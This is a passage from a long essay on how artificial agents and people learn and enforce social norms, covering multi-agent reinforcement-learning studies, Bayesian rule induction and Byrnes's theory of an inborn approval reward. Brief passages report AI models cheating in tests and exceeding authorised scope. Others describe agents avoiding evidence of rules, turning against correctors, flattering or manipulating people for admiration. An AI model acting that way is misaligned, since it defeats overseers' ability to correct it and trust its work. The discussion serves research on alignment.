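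Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still beat the agents without a classifier, but they did worse than agents with the public record. The classifier also had to stop learning partway through. When the team let it continue, the group's earnings in the cleaning game rose sharply and then fell. The researchers aren't sure why. The network may forget that free-riding is an offence once nobody does it, because the record then contains no new cases of anyone being punished for it. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but an agent with a frozen classifier can't detect a change in its group's norms.

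### A norm that nobody wanted

No agent in the berry game prefers blue, but the group can still settle on it. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't help, their classifiers learn to approve of blue. A blue field earns every agent 1 per berry, while a red field of the same size would earn half of them 2 and the other half 1. Settling on blue therefore benefits no agent and loses the group a third of what it could have earned.

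The second reward makes such a norm hard to change. An agent that zapped others for planting blue would lose 0.4 each time, because the group approves of the people it would be punishing. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their design might produce only harmful or unfair norms. They regard this as a strength in a model of human societies, which have plenty of bad norms, but it is a weakness in an agent that people are supposed to live with. The agent learns what its group punishes, which can be as poor a guide to good conduct as whom the group admires.

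### Practice in punishing

Some arbitrary norms seem to help agents learn to enforce norms. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put eight agents at a time into a world with berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate it, and from then on every berry was worth 1 point to that agent. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and couldn't easily tell which one had poisoned it. Agents that had to discover the poisonous colour for themselves never learned to avoid it.

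In a second version, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating one marked an agent with a change of colour that the other agents could see. Firing the beam normally took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target, but a shooter that hit a marked agent gained 15 points overall. The marked agent still lost 35 points, the value of nearly nine berries, usually long before the poison would have taken effect. A third version also made a harmless berry taboo, with the same penalty.

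Agents with two taboos broke them more often at first, as one would expect with twice as many forbidden berries. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one taboo, and they spent less time poisoned throughout. They also earned more as a group, but only in the middle of training. The difference was statistically significant in the third and fourth of ten training periods (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003). The group loses 20 points for each deserved punishment and 55 for each mistaken one, so an extra rule benefits the group overall only while agents still have a lot to learn.

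The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), gives the explanation. An agent uses the same skills to punish any offence (noticing the mark, getting within range and aiming), but it has to learn separately to avoid each forbidden berry. Köster and colleagues argue that a pointless taboo gives agents more practice in punishing, and that once they punish competently, everyone learns faster which berries to avoid. This account also fits another result of the 2020 experiment, in which some groups with one taboo relapsed into zapping innocent agents, while the groups with two did not.

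People may need this kind of practice too. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules about how to punish vary widely between societies, so newcomers presumably have to learn them.

Vinitsky's agents had to learn from each other what was taboo, whereas in Köster's study the programmers decided that and the game marked every offender. Köster's result suggests that a group's sanctions are poor evidence of what is taboo until its members have learned to punish the right people.

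### What a pointless rule tells a newcomer

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, had already argued that pointless rules are useful, but for a different reason. They call a rule silly if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though it needn't seem silly to the people who follow it.

One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, smoke even the feathers, and use only dark ones. On nine trips during one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An AI that copied only the steps needed to make an arrow fly would break Awá norms.

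In the researchers' model, members of a group repeatedly meet in pairs, and a third person may break a rule at the expense of one of them. He obeys if the other member, the bystander, punishes rule-breakers. When the rule is important, the potential victim gets 1 if he obeys and −1 if he doesn't. Belonging to the group is therefore worth 0.2 on average per important encounter if 60% of members are punishers, and −0.2 if only 40% are. Members don't know the true percentage. They estimate the share of punishers as α / (α + β), where the starting values of α and β reflect their prior beliefs, α goes up by one for each punisher they meet, and β goes up by one for each non-punisher.

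Silly rules add encounters in which a member can learn, at little risk, whether the bystander punishes. Suppose a newcomer starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, which means she estimates that 60% of bystanders punish. If she meets one non-punisher, her estimate drops to 40% and leaving looks attractive. In a group where nine encounters in ten involve silly rules, she will have met about ten bystanders for every important encounter. If six of those ten were punishers, her estimate is 7.2 / 12, which is again 60% but is now based on much more evidence.

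The team simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. When members were sure how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them were more likely to collapse. When members became unsure even though the share of punishers had not changed, silly rules helped if the burden was small. About three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of encounters were silly survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had in fact fallen to 40%, the groups with many silly rules broke up fastest, which was the better outcome for their members.

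All this depends on assuming that punishers punish every offence and non-punishers punish none. If the sellers in a market scold anyone without a hat but ignore fraud, a newcomer learns nothing about fraud from seeing them enforce the hat rule.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw two lessons for AI. The first is that an agent arriving somewhere new should expect the dress code to differ more than the rule against dangerous driving, because silly rules can vary between places for no reason, while important ones usually vary for a reason. The second is that an agent that can't obey every rule should give up the silly ones first. It can't do that if it knows only what people punish. If many machines ignored silly rules, people might also lose evidence about whether the important ones still hold, though the researchers leave that as a question.

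### Working out a rule from what people give up

Sanctions are rare in a group where everyone follows the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, designed an agent that can learn norms without them. It assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. When somebody passes up an easy gain, the agent infers that a norm against taking it is more likely.

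The agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land" or "if you're a cleaner, clean the river when it's more than 30% dirty". It gives each rule a prior probability of 5% and updates each one separately using Bayes' rule:

P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) · P(rule)

The agent assumes that others choose action a with a probability proportional to e^Q(a), where Q(a) is what the action is worth to them. An apple is worth 1, and breaking a rule is worth −1.

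Suppose the agent sees a woman reach an apple on her neighbour's land. To keep the sum short, assume she can only take it or walk on, and ignore anything that happens later. If there is no rule, taking the apple is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0, so she walks on with probability 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. If there is a rule, its cost cancels the value of the apple, and she walks on with probability 50%. She walks on. The new probability of the rule is

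(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.27 × 0.95) = 0.09

Seeing one person pass without taking an apple raises the agent's probability that the rule exists from 5% to 9%. If the next person takes an apple, the probability falls back to about 6%. If the agent instead sees ten people in a row pass without taking one, the probability reaches 96%, just above the 95% at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent treats a rule as real.

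The more someone gives up by holding back, the stronger the evidence that a rule exists. Each act of restraint above multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1.9. If the apple were worth 3, the multiplier would be 2.5, and if it were worth nothing, it would be 1.5. An agent that learns this way might work out why the Ik mended their roofs at night, but only if its list of possible rules included one about returning favours.

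In the main test, one learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. Within 300 steps it had picked up 83% of the norms on average, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps. However, only about a third of the rules it believed in were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody had ever done so, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. The learner also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay him and often failed.

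Duties also proved harder to hand down than prohibitions. When the researchers let old agents die and replaced them with beginners, a ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the duty to clean the river died out even when agents lived for 600 steps. Few agents had that duty, so beginners rarely saw anyone perform it.

Groups of only beginners invented norms. Each agent followed rules it thought might exist, the others took its behavior as evidence that those rules did exist, and their beliefs converged. Many of the rules were silly, such as not moving while facing east. Arbitrary norms spread here without enforcement, whereas Vinitsky's agents needed punishment to get stuck with blue berries.

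### A cost for breaking a rule one believes in

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate learning a norm from wanting to follow it. Their agent wants to because they subtract something from its reward:

reward = points from the game − Σ P(rule) · C(rule) · breach

The sum runs over the possible rules. P(rule) is how strongly the agent believes the rule holds, C(rule) is the penalty the designers have chosen for breaking it, and breach is 1 if the agent's action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If the agent is 96% sure of a rule against taking apples and the penalty is 5, taking an apple worth 1 gives it 1 − 0.96 × 5 = −3.8.

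This cost depends on what the agent believes, so it applies even if nobody sees the theft. The cost is therefore a thought-dependent reward in the sense used earlier, and it addresses the detection problem in a way that Vinitsky's design doesn't. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan remark that motivation matters less for machines than for people, since designers can often make machines want to comply.

This is easy in a program that stores its belief in each rule as a labelled number, but a large neural network has no such list for its designers to attach penalties to. Even in the simple program, the agent does better the less it believes in inconvenient rules. If it can choose what to look at, it gains by avoiding evidence that the apples belong to someone.

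### Whose norms

All these agents learned from a single group. An agent that learns from several groups also has to learn where each rule holds and for whom. If sellers in one town must wear hats and sellers in the next must not, an agent that pooled its evidence from both towns might well conclude that there is no rule about hats, and offend people in both.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation of why people behave differently with friends than at the office. It holds that people mostly decide what to do by asking something like "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?", and that the brain answers by completing a pattern from past experience, much as a language model completes a text. Communities maintain these patterns through sanctions, and the patterns differ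 between communities and change over time.

On this view, no single set of human values underlies all the local standards, so an AI developer trying to align a system should aim for conduct that the people in each setting would find appropriate. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service one, and neither standard is the true one.

This is a better account of how norms work than of which norms an agent should follow. By this account, planting blue berries is appropriate in a group that punishes planting anything else. A public record of sanctions also gives the most weight to whoever sanctions most. If landlords can evict tenants who complain, but tenants cannot punish landlords who cheat, a classifier trained on that record will learn that complaining is wrong and cheating is fine.

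*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes treating everyday rules as shortcuts to the agreements that the people affected would reach if they had time to bargain. This standard doesn't depend on who has the power to punish. An agent can follow the shortcut in ordinary cases and reason about the agreement itself in unusual ones. For instance, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer matter once the emergency is over. The tenants would count in such a bargain, though somebody still has to decide who takes part and guess what they would accept.

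Norms also change while an agent is in use. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that an agent trained on children's stories could learn outdated ideas about parenting and help perpetuate them. The frozen classifier in the cleaning game has the same weakness. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that written principles that favour judgement over fixed rules should, in theory, cope better with change. But an agent that judges when a rule has expired can also reason its way into dropping rules that still hold.

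### Knowing a rule and following it

Language models are trained on far more information about norms than any of these agents could observe. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had models rate how appropriate everyday acts are in different situations, then compared those ratings with the average human ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any single participant did. Averaging removes individual quirks, as it did for the chess programs trained on weak players, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several wouldn't necessarily correct an error.

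Predicting familiar norms well doesn't show that a model can learn unfamiliar ones. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether it can, using 48 invented norms, such as writing more than 400 words, which the model has to learn from how a community reacts. Since nobody has written about these norms, a model that follows them must have learned them during the test.

Knowing what people find appropriate doesn't guarantee appropriate conduct either. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

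The comparison makes it unlikely that capable models break rules mainly because they have never learned what people disapprove of, but it doesn't show that these models knew the rules and didn't care. Strimling's team tested different models on different norms, and manners at a job interview are very different from the limits of a software task. A model might also be able to state a rule when asked and still break it through a failure of attention or understanding. For example, it might not notice, hours into a job, that its next step breaks the rule, or it might misjudge how far its permission extends.

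Researchers could separate these explanations by stopping an agent just before a forbidden step and asking it whether the step is allowed. If it says no, but other copies of the agent in the same position take the step anyway, they probably aren't doing so out of ignorance of the rule. To find out how much the agent wants to comply, researchers could vary what it gains from breaking the rule. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring people's motivation similarly, by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. Suppose two agents can state a rule, and both follow it 98% of the time when they gain nothing by breaking it. If a large gain lowers one agent's compliance to 95% and the other's to 40%, they know the rule equally well, but only the first has much of a motive to follow it.

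## A reward for being approved of by admired people

Someone who knows a rule still needs a reason to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan provided one by programming in a penalty for breaking rules, but genes can't contain a list of rules that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes thinks that people are instead born caring how certain other people feel, and that respect for norms develops from this.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed that a single small brain circuit produces compassion, spite, and much of people's status-seeking and norm-following. He places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also handle hunger and pain. On his account, these regions follow genetically specified rules and send out the brain's rewards, while the cortex starts with no knowledge of the world and learns from experience. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain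 so much, but admits that there could equally well have been two or seven.

### What goes into the circuit

Suppose Carol runs into Doris, whom she admires. One signal in Carol's brain indicates that she is thinking of a person, and the circuit doesn't activate without it. Byrnes thinks that inborn detectors for things like faces and voices trigger this signal, and that through learning, thoughts of absent people come to trigger it too.

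Another signal carries what Doris seems to feel. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, gives the example of watching a man get punched in the stomach. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with "my stomach is getting punched", so the watcher's brain produces a faint version of the signal for cringing. This reading of another person's feelings is quick and involuntary, and it needn't lead to kindness, since an envious person can register that somebody is happy and feel worse. Byrnes thinks the circuit can respond only to feelings, because the hypothalamus can use information about pleasure or fear but not the fact that Doris is looking at a saxophone.

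If Carol's brain treats Doris as a friend, Doris's pleasure is rewarding to Carol and her displeasure is unpleasant. The effects are reversed if it treats Doris as an enemy. Byrnes leaves open how the brain decides this, but he suggests that people who bring good things, such as food when one is hungry, gradually come to be treated more as friends, and that liking or admiring someone probably has the same effect.

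The last input is how much Doris matters. Byrnes thinks the brain tracks this through bodily arousal, a jump in alertness that can last less than a second. A person may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and a boss, but dealing with the boss feels more important, so the boss's moods have a stronger effect.

### Four rewards from one circuit

The circuit doesn't check whether Doris is thinking about Carol. Byrnes argues that it doesn't need to, because it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says hello, and people doing those things are nearly always thinking about us. Carol therefore gets many of her rewards when Doris is pleased and thinking about her, so she learns to want Doris to feel good about her, as well as to feel good in general.

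Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four groups:

| | Doris is thinking about Carol | Doris is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Carol sees Doris as a friend | Approval Reward: Carol wants Doris to like her, be impressed by her and give her credit | Sympathy Reward: Carol wants Doris to be happy and not to suffer |
| Carol sees Doris as an enemy | Provocation Reward: Carol wants to pick a fight with Doris | Schadenfreude Reward: Carol wants Doris to suffer |

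Compassion and the wish for admiration don't seem to be equally strong in any given person, even if they come from the same circuit. Byrnes attributes this to the circuit firing on different occasions in different people. Someone who reacts to eye contact but barely reacts to a voice across the room gets most of her rewards while others are thinking about her, so she comes to care more about being admired than about how other people are doing. An autistic person who notices every distant voice but finds eye contact overwhelming might come to care more about how others are doing. Byrnes also predicts that thrill-seekers, whose arousal tends to be low, have a strong desire for status compared with their compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

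Sympathy Reward gives Carol a reason to relieve Doris's suffering, but also a reason to ignore it. According to *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Carol can avoid the unpleasantness by thinking about something else, persuading herself that Doris is fine, or coming to see Doris as unimportant, as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, because other people admire compassion.

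Sympathy Reward can also produce concern for things that probably feel nothing, such as teddy bears. It takes no account of what people want for themselves, so by itself it would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs it in such cases. An agent with only Sympathy Reward might avoid hurting people, but it would have little reason to respect their choices or follow their dress code.

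### Approval in rough numbers

Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams. The following formula isn't his, only a rough gloss on his description:

Approval Reward ≈ f × a × v

Here f is how far Carol sees the other person as a friend, from −1 (enemy) to 1. Her arousal, a, runs from 0 to 1, and v is how the other person seems to feel about her, from −1 to 1. Suppose three people notice Carol's new jacket. With invented numbers, their reactions have these effects on her:

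| Who reacts | f | a | Reward if they like it (v = 0.5) | Reward if they dislike it (v = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doris, an admired friend | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| A stranger | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| An enemy | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.24 | +0.24 |

Doris's opinion counts 36 times as much as the stranger's. For the enemy, f is negative, so Carol finds the enemy's irritation pleasant, which is Provocation Reward. Byrnes puts f at about 0 for strangers until one finds a way to judge them. The table gives the stranger a slightly positive f because people tend to enjoy a stranger's compliment.

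Byrnes now thinks that how much people want someone's approval depends on how high the stakes feel. He used to think it depended on how much they admire that person. Carol would get a reward of 0.135 for the same compliment from a boss she mildly likes (f = 0.3, a = 0.9), but only 0.02 from a small cousin who adores her (f = 0.8, a = 0.05). Byrnes saw something like this in his nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration but cared very little about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

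Admiration still matters in this version, because it raises both numbers. Carol would lose something if Doris spurned her, so meeting Doris feels important. But power raises arousal too, and Byrnes suspects that even height does, because a tall person might be able to beat us up. An agent with this reward would therefore also seek the approval of powerful people it didn't see as enemies, so a friendly gang leader would have a lot of influence over it.

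Whether stakes are high in this sense depends on how the person feels. Byrnes says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for him. He takes this as a sign that the desire for admiration is inborn, since someone who had only learned that admiration is useful should prefer the official's admiration.

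The friend-or-enemy input is the weakest part of the scheme. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed to research from 1988 which found that when someone outdid people at something they cared about, they felt more threatened if that person was close to them. Under the scheme, a friend's happiness at winning should be rewarding, but in this case it may hurt. The reader added that people can admire a rival's courage or pity a wounded enemy. A rival's grudging praise is also often pleasant, but in the table it lowers Carol's reward by 0.24.

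Byrnes answers a similar question about "frenemies". He thinks a person can seem like a friend when we attend to one thing about them and an enemy when we attend to another, and that we can switch rapidly between the two. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If f can change from one thought to the next, almost any reaction fits some value of f, unless researchers can measure f separately.

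Multiplication is also too simple at the extremes. Byrnes thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, so meeting an idol may be overwhelming instead of wonderful. He also expects friend and enemy to have different kinds of effect, much as hunger and fullness do, rather than the same effect with opposite signs.

### How admiration becomes a motive to imitate

Suppose Carol admires Doris, so f and a are both high, and Carol has noticed that Doris loves baggy jeans. When Carol wears a pair, Doris looks at her with pleasure, so v is positive and Carol's circuit produces a reward. The reward raises the value of what Carol had in mind just before it, which includes wearing baggy jeans. The next time she gets dressed, her value function gives the jeans a higher score. She now wants to wear them, even if she isn't thinking about what Doris could do for her.

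Carol wants to do what Doris would like to see her do, which is often, but not always, what Doris does. If Doris smokes and hates it, Carol earns no approval by smoking. If Doris is proud of owning the only green hat in town, Carol would annoy her by buying one. In Najar's value shaping, by contrast, Doris's choice itself acts as a reward, so both the cigarettes and the hat would become more attractive to Carol. Researchers could compare the two accounts by having an admired person choose something while making clear that they would rather others didn't.

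An agent that learned from approval would be somewhat less prone to copying pointless habits. The formal agent described earlier would copy an honest seller's hat whether or not anyone cared about it. An agent with Approval Reward would copy the hat only if the seller, or someone else whose opinion mattered to it, liked seeing people in hats. It would also adopt hats as a social norm if everyone in the market expected people to wear them. But an admired person can be pleased by behavior that is worse than their own. For example, an honest seller who enjoys flattery would teach the agent to flatter.

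When someone finds a lost wallet, the person they admire is usually not there to see what they do with it. Byrnes thinks that merely imagining that person's approval brings a faint reward, which would extend the desire for approval to actions that nobody sees.

### Credit, popularity and the norms of idols

People often feel strongly about us because of something we have done to them or for them. Approval Reward therefore makes it pleasant to get credit, and unpleasant to get blame, from friends and idols (Byrnes's shorthand for people whose f and a are both high). At best this makes people want to help, but at worst they sugar-coat bad news, fight over credit or pretend not to have noticed a problem.

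Friends and idols can also feel good about someone simply because they like her. She finds this rewarding too, so people come to want to be liked and admired, which leads them to seek prestige. Byrnes used to think this desire required its own inborn drive, but he now regards it as another effect of the same reward. He attributes the pursuit of dominance to a separate drive to be feared.

The same reward makes people follow norms, but only the norms of people whose opinion matters to them. In Byrnes's example, 13-year-olds think 17-year-olds are awesome and 40-year-olds are irrelevant, so they copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds, or even make a show of breaking them. Many apparent rebels are also following norms, which they learned from a different group or from film characters. People can also win approval without following norms. For example, the first person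 to wear a new style breaks with custom but hopes her friends will like it.

So a designer can't assume that an agent with Approval Reward will respect the norms of the people around it. It might be polite to its programmers and contemptuous of its users if it reacted strongly only to the programmers' opinions. The reward also doesn't favour good norms over bad ones. If everybody in a group likes an activity mainly because the others like it, the group can end up caring deeply about almost anything, as Vinitsky's agents did when they settled on blue berries.

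People can also make disapproval hurt less without changing their behaviour. If Carol's friends sneer at her hobby, she may stop mentioning it, or find new friends who share it. She might even start to see her critics as enemies. In the formula, a critic with f = 0.8, a = 0.9 and v = −0.5 lowers her reward by 0.36. If f dropped to −0.1, the same sneer would raise it by 0.045. An artificial agent with the same reward would have the same incentive to turn against whoever corrects it.

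Byrnes thinks powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers partly because they can choose their company. The people around them also want the approval of someone important, which can turn a frank adviser into a flatterer. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but he has felt a strong pull to please the few famous people he has met.

A reader asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes replied that they do, to some extent, since friends enjoy each other's company. But he added that if Zoe will admire Carol whatever Carol does, talking to Zoe starts to feel less important to Carol. Carol's arousal drops, she takes Zoe for granted, and she goes off to impress somebody else. This fits badly with his account of powerful people and their flatterers, whose praise should become less rewarding in the same way, though it may still be more pleasant than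 criticism.

### How punishment could have begun

If Carol's friends admire honesty, she can also win their approval by criticising liars. Her friends then associate her with honesty, just as they do when she tells the truth. Byrnes therefore sees norm enforcement as an extension of norm-following.

A reader objected that this works only in a group where people already punish each other. Carol expects approval for scolding a liar because she knows that people scold those who break norms they care about. If nobody had ever scolded anyone, she would have no reason to think that scolding Ella would make Carol herself look honest. Nobody else would have a reason either, so nobody would start. Sympathy for victims might have prompted people to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

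Byrnes answered with a two-step explanation that starts with conflicts unrelated to norms. Suppose Alice wants pizza for dinner, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's pleading makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain shifts Beth somewhat towards "enemy". Alice gets angry, and while angry she finds it rewarding to provoke Beth or see her suffer, so she punishes her.

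Everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that people who treat someone as an enemy usually dislike what that person is doing, so they use anger as evidence of what people care about. If Ella lies and Carol gets angry with her, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty. Carol expects this, and the prospect of Doris's approval makes getting angry with Ella attractive. She may work herself up into real anger or just act angry.

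The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how the brain moves someone from friend to enemy, which he hasn't worked out in detail. The account also applies to norms that can be broken without harming anyone, since Doris can draw the same conclusion about baggy jeans as about honesty. Vinitsky's team gave their agents a built-in reward for zapping whatever the group disapproved of. If Byrnes is right, people don't need such a reward, because they learn that they win approval by joining in when the group punishes someone.

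His answer complicates his plans for AI, however. He would like to keep f positive at all times in an artificial agent, so that it never felt spite or enjoyed a fight. Yet in his explanation, punishment first arose from those reactions. An agent without them could still learn to enforce norms among people, who already punish each other, but a society of only such agents might punish only harm, out of sympathy for the victims. That could be an improvement, since few people want a machine to criticize their clothes, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that newcomers also learn from the enforcement of silly rules.

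Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would give an agent without spite enough reason to stop bullies. He is less sure that spite can be left out altogether. The circuit uses one's own feelings to interpret other people's, so an agent that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others. He suggests that the agent might need a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training.

### Do people just want status?

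A popular rival theory holds that people mainly seek status and hide this from themselves. In *The Folly of Fools* (2011), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that humans evolved to deceive themselves because people who believe their own lies are better at fooling others. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson applied the idea to everyday life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). On this view, a man who gives to charity largely to impress people may sincerely believe he does it for the poor, and his sincerity makes him more impressive.

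Byrnes accepts that people want status and tend to believe what suits them, but he rejects the idea of a special instinct for self-deception because he doesn't see how genes could produce one. If the cortex learns all its concepts from experience, genes have no way to pick out one of them and distort it. He compares this to a programmer who can edit the code that trains an image classifier but has no control over the training pictures, and so can't make the network confused about the tyres of one particular model of car.

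He makes a similar argument against an inborn desire for status itself. Status is an abstract idea that a child has to learn, whereas a circuit in the hypothalamus could plausibly respond to a signal for another person's pleasure. In his theory, that response produces status-seeking, credit-seeking and norm-following as by-products, and none of the three exists for the sake of the others.

Simler and Hanson offer laughter as evidence for self-deception. They think there must be a reason why hardly anyone knows the purpose of laughter when everyone knows the purpose of flinching, which is also involuntary. Byrnes replies that people start out ignorant of everything, and that the purpose of laughter is just harder to work out than that of flinching.

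Byrnes's theory and the theory that people only want status often predict the same behaviour. Suppose Carol brings Zoe good news. If Carol only wants status, she tells Zoe so that Zoe will think more highly of her. According to Byrnes, Zoe's happiness is itself the reward, and Zoe's higher opinion of Carol is a bonus. He calls this a minor dispute. He sees a clearer difference when people defend a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them for it. He attributes this to pride, which in his theory also comes from Approval Reward. The status theory would have to say that these people secretly hope to impress someone else, or that their instincts have misfired.

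Byrnes's argument about genes depends on his claim that the cortex starts from scratch, which evolutionary psychologists who believe in specialised inborn modules would reject. His theory may also conflict with Trivers's less than he suggests, because Trivers mostly explains what self-flattery is good for, while Byrnes asks what produces it. Heyes argued that these are separate questions in the case of copying. Ordinary wishful thinking could produce much convenient self-deception without a dedicated instinct.

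The difference between the theories could matter a lot for an artificial agent. An agent that cared only about its future standing would have a reason to manipulate people into admiring it. Byrnes concedes that Approval Reward creates some of this motive too, but he thinks it also creates desires about how to act, like those that make a person unwilling to tell one lie to prevent five other lies.

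### What neuroscientists have found

Byrnes considers the division between a learning cortex and a hard-wired source of rewards "rock-solid", and he is nearly as confident that the brain briefly reads other people's feelings. But he describes the compassion and spite circuit itself as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has identified the cell groups he proposes for "friend" and "enemy". He guesses that they lie in the middle part of the hypothalamus, possibly among the hundreds of small, unstudied groups of neurons there.

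He models them on hunger, which neuroscientists understand much better. Some neurons in the hypothalamus are active when an animal is hungry, and a neighbouring group is active when it is full. The two groups inhibit each other. A candidate for the arousal input is the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. Neither finding shows that the brain multiplies arousal by friendliness.

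Research on mice supports the broader idea that the hypothalamus controls social behaviour. The Transmitter's *Newly found hypothalamus circuits shape bullying behaviors in mice* reports that activating some neurons in one part of the hypothalamus makes male mice attack, while activating others there makes them freeze in fear. Two newer studies found that circuits involving the same area help mice learn to avoid bullies and restrain their own aggression.

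Careaga's *Mapping the Neural Circuit of Social Avoidance* describes a related discovery by Dayu Lin's team at New York University. When oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain, reaches part of the hypothalamus, it helps mice that have lost a fight remember whom to avoid. The brain would need a process like this to mark particular individuals as enemies. But the mice may avoid the winner simply because they are afraid of him, and there is no sign that they would enjoy his suffering.

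Another mouse experiment suggests that the brain might not have separate friend and enemy cells. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* describes how Anderson and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons that researchers had thought were specific to aggression, and found that they didn't fire consistently while the mice were being aggressive. In a 2023 study, the team instead reported a stable pattern in the activity of the whole population. This counts against the idea that each cell stands for "enemy", but not against the circuit, because a population of cells could carry the friend-or-enemy value collectively.

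The value may also depend on circumstances that have little to do with the other individual. According to the review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, the brain's response to company depends on social memory and rank, and may shift from positive to negative as isolation lasts longer. If its designers copied this feature, an agent that spent months alone might care less about anyone's approval.

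Rats sometimes help each other, which Byrnes takes as a hint that they might have at least the compassionate half of the circuit. In one experiment he cites, rats freed a trapped rat, but only if they felt friendly towards it. He points out that there are simpler explanations; for instance, a happy rat might make a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding. He knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to make a hated rat suffer, beyond the usual threats and attacks.

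None of these animal studies tests whether an individual finds it rewarding to be well thought of, which matters most for norms. Byrnes suggests starting with the brain's detectors for other members of the species, following their connections into the hypothalamus, and studying the cell groups there one at a time. If he is right, some cells should respond to another animal's pleasure, and their effect on reward should reverse when that animal becomes an enemy.

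Researchers could also test the theory in people without finding the cells. Byrnes thinks that one form of sociopathy comes from low arousal. Since arousal multiplies every reward from this circuit but not most other rewards, people with this form should care unusually little about their friends' suffering or opinion of them, yet enjoy food as much as anyone. If many of them had low arousal and little compassion but still craved approval, that would count against his claim that compassion and the desire for approval come from one circuit.

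## Letting the reward function read the agent's thoughts

Approval Reward has to respond to beliefs, such as Carol's belief that Doris admires her, and that is hard to arrange in a learning machine. A programmer can reward an agent for reaching a coin by writing code that checks the coin's position, because the programmer knows where the game stores it. But nobody knows in advance where an agent will store the idea that somebody admires it. The agent builds its picture of the world from experience, as an enormous collection of unlabelled patterns. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes illustrates one entry as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

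Pattern 387294 might relate to doorknobs in another copy of the agent with a different upbringing, so a programmer who writes the reward function before training can't know which pattern will mean "this person admires me". Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The same problem arises in how genes specify a brain's rewards.

### How a brain could label its own patterns

Byrnes's solution starts with detectors that need no learning. He thinks the brainstem contains simple circuits that respond to a skittering shape, a face or a human voice. They detect blobs and movements rather than recognise objects, so the spider detector also reacts to centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that sits still. But genes can specify where a detector's signal goes, so the brain's reward function can use it.

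The same signal can also serve as a label. Byrnes proposes that another circuit, a predictor, receives the patterns that are active in the cortex and learns to guess what the detector will report. Each wrong guess adjusts its connections. A simple rule of this kind is

p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(y − p)xᵢ

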